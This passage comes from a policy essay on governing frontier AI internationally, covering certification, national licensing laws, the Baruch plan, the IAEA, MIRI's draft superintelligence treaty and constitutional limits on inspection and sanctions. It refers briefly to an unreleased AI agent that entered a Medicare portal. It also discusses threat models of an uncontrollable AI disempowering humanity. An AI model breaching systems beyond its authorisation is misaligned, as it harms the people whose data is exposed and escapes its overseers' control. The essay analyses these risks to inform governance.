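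That dependence became visible in June 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after their safeguards reportedly failed. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days (see also Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A government whose companies rely on such models would have reason to hesitate before joining trade restrictions against the United States.

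Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group and headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues for the financial model. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) observes that nuclear programmes belonged to states and had identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. She would start with agreed norms and turn them into tests of real-world results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Compliance would bring market access, and failure would bring rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is necessary, but that a coalition such as the G20 would also have to add pressure.

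Unlike jurisdictional certification, her proposal would have expert panels from government and industry assess companies as well as states. A company would have to satisfy assessors its own parliament had not appointed, some of whom might come from its competitors. Direct assessment could reveal failings that a national regulator had missed or hidden, but the company would need a right to see the findings and answer them.

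In September, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Each side still has to be confident that the other has held back. Certification can show that a country has a law and a regulator, but rivals would probably also want evidence from the data centres.

The political setting has changed since 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a collection of overlapping institutions rather than a single global body. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. More than 30 countries also backed a declaration urging governments to explore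 whether AI needs a new institution.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to act without waiting for the two leading powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan to open these countries' combined market only to companies that accept independent audits and testing before release. Because the condition applies to companies rather than governments, it could reward a careful American developer even while Washington refused to regulate. But developers that did not need the market could ignore it, and so could a government that wanted their models for its own use.

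China proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Two rival bodies might each certify friendly countries, and a country on poor terms with both could lose its supply of chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Which national laws would pass

The 2023 proposal assumed that the leading AI states would soon have licensing or a close substitute. Their laws have developed unevenly since then.

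| Jurisdiction | Binding duties on frontier developers | Permission before training or release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | No | Yes, on the EU market |
| California and New York | Yes (New York from January 2027) | No | Mainly fines |
| US federal government | No general law | No | Used in June 2026, without a licensing law |
| China | Yes | Before release of many public services | Yes |

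Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the provider to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions.

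This is substantial regulation, but the law does not license firms or data centres, and a company does not need permission to begin training a model or to release one. The law also largely exempts research and testing before release, so it might not have covered an unreleased agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the EU's July amendments kept the rules for general-purpose models. The EU postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready. An international certifier would also need such tools.

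California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents. New York will add similar duties in 2027. Neither state issues licences. Even if they did, a certifier could not easily accept California in place of the United States, although several leading developers are based there. The constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, so California could not promise to restrict imports or exports.

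Congress could also override the state laws. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal legislation with at least five elements and opposes a broad override.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for the security of frontier models in June 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it, and that alone would make it fail the certification test. A company can break the accord and keep operating, whereas under a licensing system a regulator could withdraw its licence.

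The United States might still create a licensing body that could pass international certification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the government and industry could agree on a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that registers and disciplines stockbrokers under government supervision. If Congress gave it the power, such a body could license AI firms. It would need to be independent of the largest firms, because they would have most of the expertise and probably provide most of the funding.

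The June directive to Anthropic shows the risk of having no licensing law. Washington was able to take two models away from users worldwide, but Biometric Update notes questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. A licensing statute would normally set out the grounds for suspension, require reasons and provide an appeal, so it would protect a developer and its customers better than the present American arrangement does.

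China's rules come closest to licensing in form. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials can delay or prevent a release. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses without offering it to the public, so they would miss many of the risks the three licences address.

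Those rules also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, finds that China's extensive digital law remains in tension with human rights and upholds the principle of party rule. An assessor who checked only whether a government required permission before release would rate highly a system that also censors speech. The international standard would therefore have to limit licensing to grave dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and certification should not reward any further control of a model's output.

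Other countries have fewer binding AI laws. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* notes that Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute and that India's guidelines are not binding. Australia plans a regulator and mandatory standards but has not announced a licensing requirement.

If certification required all three licences today, no leading AI jurisdiction would pass. A standard based on results, or one that accepted a close substitute for licensing, would probably favour the EU, because its authorities can examine a model and remove it from the market. The international body could begin with mandatory testing, incident reporting and a legal power to halt a dangerous model, and ask for licences later.

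The legal scholar Federico Fusco proposes another alternative to licensing in a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update. Developers of models with serious cyber capabilities would notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and restrict access to the most dangerous functions. Notification interferes less with research and speech than licensing does, because a company may normally proceed unless someone stops it. Licensing requires the company to wait for approval, which seems safer when a mistake could be irreversible. The case for requiring permission is therefore strongest for the small number of training runs that could produce an uncontrollable or mass-casualty capability.

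### A parliament's freedom to refuse

Certification leaves most democratic controls in place. Parliament writes the licensing law, ministers answer for the regulator, and courts can overturn its decisions. Voters can elect a government that promises to repeal the law. The international body cannot order a company to do anything.

A country whose parliament refuses a standard may still lose export sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a country sells $10 billion of AI products abroad each year, spread evenly across the world market. If certified states make up a fifth of that market, refusal costs the country $2 billion a year. If they make up four-fifths, it costs $8 billion, and the country's developers may also lose their supply of chips. A larger coalition puts more pressure on careless states, but it also leaves careful democracies with less real choice, which makes it harder to meet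 Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that consent be substantially voluntary.

The rule that every certified state must enforce the trade restrictions adds to this pressure. A state could adopt every safety standard and still lose its certificate because its parliament refused to enforce the restrictions against a neighbour. The parliament might have good reasons to refuse, for example if the neighbour was poor and had failed an audit for lack of staff.

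Defenders of certification can reply that nobody has a right to sell a product to people who consider it unsafe. Mexico's legislature could run its aviation regulator as it liked, but it had no right to unlimited routes into American airports. Importing countries have parliaments too, and their voters may want protection. This reply is persuasive for frontier models, particularly because they can injure people who never bought them. It is much weaker for ordinary goods that involve AI, or when a country achieves the same safety by another method.

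The penalties should therefore apply only to frontier models, advanced chips and large-scale computing. Standards should specify the result and let each parliament choose the means. A state that fails an assessment should face restrictions only after it has received the reasons, time to correct the problem and a hearing before an independent panel.

Trade law would give countries facing these restrictions little protection in the meantime. Trager and colleagues think it would permit the restrictions, because governments may act to protect life, health and essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. But the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, so a country that suspected protectionism might never get a final ruling.

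The speed that makes the plan attractive also limits parliamentary scrutiny. If ministers founded the body by declaration, as the G7 did with FATF, no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. The body could then change its standards quickly. Trager cites FATF, which adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few parliaments can properly examine a new set of duties in that time, and refusing them later could put the country's certificate at risk.

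National law can restore some of the lost control. It could require a parliamentary vote before the country joined, let the regulator adopt technical changes such as a new computing threshold, and leave any new offence or duty to parliament. Emergency rules could take effect at once but lapse after six months unless parliament confirmed them. The international body would have to accept that timetable when it assessed the country. Parliaments would also need a way to influence standards before they are adopted, which would be hardest for countries without a seat on the body's board.

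## The case for international inspection and direct control

Certification is slow. Mexico, for example, took more than two years to regain its American aviation rating. That delay is tolerable for airlines, because investigators can learn from a crash and help prevent the next one. Advocates of direct control think some technologies could do irreparable damage, so no government should be free to get them wrong even once. They want an international body to inspect laboratories, stop dangerous work or take it over. In 1946 the United States proposed the most ambitious arrangement of this kind, for atomic energy.

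### The atomic authority of 1946

Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, led the committee that produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. Its consultants worked under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report started from the technical problem that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If nations ran such plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material through every plant and guess what each government intended. The consultants expected national rivalry to wreck any system that relied on inspection alone.

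The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, and would own and run every plant able to make the explosive material for a bomb. Governments and firms could do safer work under its licence, such as making isotopes for hospitals. Since nobody else could lawfully run an enrichment plant, inspectors could treat any plant they found outside the authority's control as a violation, without having to establish its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory.

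President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of it and added penalties for violations. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment, because a penalty would not deter a country that could block it. The Soviet Union, which relied on its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually find a majority, refused. Acheson also disliked the addition because he thought that formally removing the veto would not help anyone punish a great power without a war.

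The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Moscow objected to foreign ownership and inspection of its industry as well. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Stalin already had a bomb programme, which produced a successful test in August 1949. He might have rejected any version of the plan, so the dispute over the veto may not have decided the outcome.

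### Inspection without ownership

The IAEA, founded in 1957, requires states to give up much less control. They keep their mines and reactors, and even the enrichment plants that Acheson and Lilienthal's group thought no nation should run. They declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The board can only report a violator to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

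In Iran, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reliably checked what they were allowed to see, but they needed outside help to learn where to look, and their findings did not bind any government. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015 that limited the programme and allowed extensive monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

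Inspection still seems much better than trust. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of it until defectors revealed the programme.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for AI because its compulsory inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, while the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed choose which civilian sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the leading powers. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces, are a closer model. They worked for many years, but Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Neither country could appeal to a higher authority.

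### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, wants inspection combined with a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Under the draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

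The upper figure is the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would have required a national licence. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them.

To enforce these limits, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. The rule would cover clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years. A hobbyist could therefore keep a small cluster without posing much danger. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA, which already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, as evidence that such monitoring is practical.

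Counting chips would not be enough if training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, or 81 times less. Sixteen chips could do that much computing in nine days. The draft treaty therefore also bans conducting, publishing or teaching research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the treaty's staff could track where some of them worked. These restrictions are the heaviest burden the draft places on individual rights, and they are a separate issue from the constitutional limits on inspectors. Its drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary.

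The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which would act only by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing. Baruch had wanted to deny great powers a veto, but this draft gives the United States and China one each and leaves most other countries without a vote. The council could amend the treaty for everyone, so Australia's parliament might approve the original text and the country could later be bound by an amendment that neither parliament nor the government had voted on.

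*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), spreads power more widely. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, would elect ten members of a 15-seat council. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, without a veto. A majority could order an inspection. This is fairer to smaller countries, but the United States and China would have to accept inspections even if they had voted against them, which is close to what the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

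Under the version with the two-member council, a state that learned of a forbidden project could stop it with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Only states could bring disputes to the council. The draft provides no international court for a company whose computing run was stopped by inspectors, or for people living near a data centre bombed by another country.

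A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked afterwards if it began forbidden work. These conditions would stop a careless state from simply withdrawing, but would also leave voters little real choice.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course threatens liberty more, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a serious reply if someone is likely to build such a system soon. Otherwise, citizens would accept new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that would not have happened anyway.

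The draft would also do little about incidents like the Medicare breach. An agent that a company had already trained could keep running, because inspectors would mainly look for new training. The drafters considered this acceptable in 2025, when it was not obvious that running existing models could speed the creation of superintelligence. They warned that controls would have to become more invasive once it could.

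### A conditional pause

A less drastic treaty would allow large training runs to continue until an examiner found a reason to stop them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a network of national AI safety institutes set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during development. The institutes would have access to each model's inner workings, and accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, which would close a gap in the certification scheme.

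This design fits existing democratic institutions fairly well. A national government would enforce the pause, so a developer could presumably challenge it in a national court. But the institutes in the network might disagree with each other. An institute may get full access and security clearance only for models developed in its own country, so the others would often have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain whose judgement would prevail if the American institute cleared an American model and the Chinese institute objected. They also recommend no procedure for appeals or withdrawal.

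The institutes would also need tests that could justify a pause, and existing tests are weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer every question about a virus and still be unable to help a novice make one. With such weak tests, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. The proposed treaty requires the institutes to be convinced that a model is acceptably safe, so a developer could lose a year's work because nobody knew how to test the model. Requiring proof of danger instead would let a dangerous model through for the same reason.

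### One developer for the world

The closest successor to the Atomic Development Authority would be an international body with a monopoly on building the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare this monopoly with other ways of governing dangerous technologies. They argue that it would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

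Monitoring can be lighter under a monopoly for much the same reason as in 1946. If many companies may train frontier models under certain conditions, inspectors must examine each company's code, data and test results to check that it meets them. If only one body may train them, inspectors need only check that nobody else is doing a large training run. They could rely more on data about electricity use and chip sales, and would have less reason to read a company's secrets or question its staff.

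An international AI monopoly would require governments to give up developing the technology themselves. A country that disliked the monopoly's decisions could not develop a rival model or ask a domestic company to do so. Its parliament could question its delegate on the governing board, but the monopoly's engineers would answer to many governments at once. Customers and workers would have no competitor to turn to. If AI became essential to armies, hospitals and tax offices, the board could put pressure on a government just by limiting its access to AI.

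The 1946 protection against seizure, which was to spread facilities among countries, also works badly for AI. A seized enrichment plant stays in one place, but a thief can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere. Spreading AI facilities among countries would give more governments the opportunity to steal a model.

Proposals differ on how much the monopoly should build. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the rules they themselves propose. That seems right, because international ownership does not make a model easier to control.

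| Design | Who licenses | Who inspects | Who can order a halt | Who can appeal | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The authority, for safer work; it runs the rest | The authority | The authority; the Security Council punishes states without a veto | Not settled in 1946 | Not settled in 1946 |
| IAEA system | National regulators | The IAEA | National regulators; the Security Council can impose sanctions | Firms in national courts; states through the board or arbitration | Three months' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
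| MIRI draft with two-member council | American and Chinese inspectors, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China | The technical body; member states may use force as a last resort | States only, to the council | Twelve months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters |
| Conditional treaty | No separate licence; safety institutes must accept the risk | Safety institutes and accredited auditors, perhaps with an international inspectorate | Safety institutes decide and governments enforce | Not specified | Not specified |
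| International monopoly | Nobody outside the monopoly may build frontier models | An international inspectorate looking for rival projects | The monopoly's governing board | Depends on its founding treaty | Depends on its founding treaty |

The table's last two columns, appeal and exit, contain the least detail, although they matter most to people who want to contest a decision. Drafters have thought more about stopping dangerous projects than about people the authority wrongly stops.

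### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument for such powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thought this might be luck, and people cannot put a discovery back in the urn.

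He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world cannot reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

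If anyone could make a weapon able to destroy a city from household materials, and one person in ten million did so, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 attackers. A police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom thought that only extremely effective preventive policing would work against such a technology, and he imagined everyone wearing a device that constantly recorded what they did. Strong global governance would address a different danger, in which states had an incentive to strike first or to let a shared harm grow. Such governance might also be needed to make every state adopt the policing.

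Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example that makes the first danger more plausible. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and spread the chemicals, and Bostrom's argument applies fully only when those steps become easy too.

Bostrom's conclusion also requires that some dangerous technology be within reach, that governments be unable to prevent its discovery or build a defence in time, and that the new powers work. He did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true. He also accepted that surveillance and global governance carry grave risks, including tyranny, so a reason for creating them might not outweigh the reasons against.

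The main objection is that such powers would outlast the danger. The officials who hold them would help decide whether the danger had passed, and could cite secret evidence. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, but only after parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. National voters can at least elect a government that promises to repeal such laws. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that tyranny would last longer under a world government, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

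Fixed expiry dates would help, but they could end the controls while the danger remained. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and its restrictions would ease only when the council agreed, so either Washington or Beijing could prolong them. It would be safer to make the intrusive powers lapse unless national parliaments renewed them, and to keep the register of chips. A tyrant would gain much less from knowing where the chips are than from knowing what each researcher is working on.

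### Whether one failure could be final

All these proposals depend heavily on the factual claim that one failure could be irreversible. If a technology has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁰). Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible if people can recover from the first disaster, because regulators can learn from it and lower the risk. If recovery is impossible, the evidence would come too late to use, and waiting may be fatal.

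Scher and colleagues base their case on the view that developers cannot reliably control what their models will do, and that a sufficiently capable AI could permanently disempower humanity. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Because no such AI has existed, these estimates are informed opinions rather than measured frequencies. They are reason enough to plan for the danger, but they cannot establish how large it is.

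If the claim is true, an authority should be able to act before any harm occurs, and should accept some mistaken halts. But that does not show which authority to create. A monopoly could make the fatal mistake itself, and a world tyranny might also be irreversible. Supporters of a particular design therefore need evidence that it would reduce the risk of a fatal mistake by more than it would increase the risk of tyranny.

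If the claim is false, the answer depends on how bad a recoverable failure could be. An engineered pandemic might kill millions without ending civilisation. That risk would still justify international inspection and emergency halts, with appeals and expiry dates, but hardly a general ban on research or a right to bomb another country's data centres. For harms on the scale of the Medicare breach, national licensing, compensation and mandatory incident reporting should be enough, with certification to put pressure on careless states.

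Governments have to choose before they know which case applies. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because chips spread, states may build secret facilities, and better methods make small clusters more dangerous. These are good reasons to register chips and test inspection methods now, since both would be harder later and neither interferes much with what people may say or study. They are weaker reasons to ban research now, because governments could still impose a ban later, though possibly too late.

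## Can international inspection and sanctions respect constitutional rights?

International inspectors have visited privately owned American chemical plants since 2000, under a treaty that Congress had to reconcile with the constitution's limits on searches. European courts faced a similar problem with sanctions, because governments were freezing people's money at the direction of a United Nations committee that heard no defence. These are probably the closest precedents for inspecting an AI laboratory or cutting off its supplies.

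### Inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2002) called its verification rules the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty, since they cover civilian as well as government sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit plants that members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it (Tucker, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2001).

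The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a judge's warrant. To search for evidence of a crime, officials need probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors also need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but to get one they need only show that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. Four justices explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot remove such protections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may consider its constitutional rules on searches when deciding how much access to give. If it limits access for that reason, it must try to settle the suspicion in some other way.

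The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* therefore requires officials to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. A judge has to issue it promptly if officials swear that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it properly and that the visit stays within set limits. Unless the most dangerous chemicals are involved, a site can have only one routine inspection per calendar year. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Another government's suspicion might not establish probable cause, so an American judge could stop a search that the OPCW's council had allowed.

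The owner receives written notice with the inspectors' names, normally within six hours of the OPCW's own notification. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, which helps keep the visit from becoming a search for unrelated offences. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. If an inspector leaks a company's secrets, the company can sue the US government, which gave up its immunity from such claims. The company must give a year's notice, but once it makes a basic case, the government has to disprove it.

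Congress also added three exemptions. The president may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. No sample may leave the country for analysis. Companies need not report mixtures that contain only low concentrations of the less dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists, or admit routine inspectors to check them. The president's power to refuse inspections and the ban on exporting samples remain in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*).

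Amy Smithson objected to the first two while Congress was still debating them. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), she argued that a presidential refusal would directly contradict the duty to accept challenge inspections. She wrote that inspectors would seldom need an outside laboratory, because they carried their own equipment, but that a laboratory's analysis could be crucial in showing whether a country had cheated. She predicted that other governments would exploit the same loopholes. Three years later, Tucker reported that India and Russia had taken first steps toward copying the American exemptions. He thought that the power to refuse inspections, even if never used, would leave the United States in a weak position if a country such as Iran turned inspectors away.

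These criticisms have little to do with the warrant rules. The Fourth Amendment did not require any of the three exemptions, and Tucker did not count warrants among them. Much of the other damage he described also came from policy rather than constitutional requirements. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, and in 1999 European states refused further inspections of their own industry until it complied. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2001, and none appears to have done so since, so nobody knows how an American judge would handle one. The OPCW has confirmed that its members, including the United States, destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The exemptions did not prevent this destruction, but they matter more for finding hidden weapons than for counting declared ones.

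### Bond and the federalism limit

The 1998 Act also makes it a federal crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, which it defines broadly enough to cover almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The woman suffered a minor burn that was easily treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon.

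In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the judgment against Carol Anne Bond. Six of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, reasoned that states ordinarily punish local assaults, so they would not read a federal statute as covering such assaults without a clear indication that Congress intended it to. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers over local matters that it would otherwise lack, which the court had accepted in a 1920 case about migratory birds. The other three justices wanted to limit that power. According to LexPlug's *Bond v. United States*, a study aid, Justice Samuel Alito thought treaties could address only matters of legitimate international concern.

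For an AI treaty, this rule mainly affects drafting. Congress can already regulate large training runs as interstate commerce, and a statute naming a computing threshold would give the clear indication the court wanted. An offence of "misusing dangerous AI" would be more vulnerable to challenge, because a prosecutor might apply it to someone who used a chatbot to harass a neighbour.

### The national security exclusion

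The United States gave itself a wider exemption from nuclear inspection. An Additional Protocol lets the IAEA visit more places and demand more information than its basic agreements do. The five recognised nuclear-armed states need not accept one, but all five, and India, negotiated versions that differ considerably from the IAEA's model, according to NTI (2021), a Washington research organisation.

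The State Department's analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, explains that the American version of the protocol has a national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold access to activities of direct national security significance and to associated locations and information. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, no Defense or Energy Department site of that kind may be declared or inspected, even if the department no longer uses it. If a defence contractor has to report work under the protocol, DFARS, the Defense Department's procurement rules, requires the programme manager either to assess whether an inspector could safely visit or to justify the exclusion in writing. At places that remain open to inspection, officials still need the owner's consent or a warrant under the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary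 access*.

The exclusion does fairly little harm to the nuclear system because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, and inspectors are not trying to prove that it has none. In an AI treaty, it could defeat the purpose. A company may train civilian and military models on the same chips, so a defence contract might exempt its largest data centre from inspection. A narrower exclusion could let a government keep a model's purpose secret but still require the government to show how many chips it has and how much computing they have done.

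### Kadi and the frozen assets

On 17 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every member state had to freeze the assets of people on the list, and the European Union froze Kadi's two days later. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. To get off the list he had to persuade a government to take up his case with the committee, where any member could block his removal.

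Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court declined to review the listing, except against a few norms so basic that they bind even the Security Council. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's resolution, and that no international agreement could displace the EU's own constitutional principles. The EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court nevertheless let the freeze continue for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its procedure before Kadi could move his money.

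The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He then brought a second case. In December 2009, while that case was pending, the Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent official who hears people seeking removal from the list, gathers information about them and reports to the committee. From June 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agreed to keep the name or a member referred the matter to the Council. The committee removed Kadi from the list in October 2012.

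In Kadi's second case, decided in July 2013, the European Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for putting someone on a sanctions list is specific and supported by evidence. Officials may keep secret material from the listed person, but if they also keep it from the judges, the court will decide without it. The EU had no evidence to support the allegations against Kadi, so his second listing was also unlawful.

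Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list and waited almost seven for a judgment in his favour. That judgment bound only the EU, and other countries still had to keep his assets frozen. The Security Council never said it created the Ombudsperson because of his case, but the timing and the complaints of European governments make a connection likely. The Ombudsperson has less power than a court, since the post covers only one sanctions list and its holder cannot order a government to hand over intelligence. A treaty that let an AI authority blacklist a company or researcher would raise the same problems. Its drafters could require reasons, evidence and an independent review from the start instead of waiting for someone to sue.

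### When courts defer

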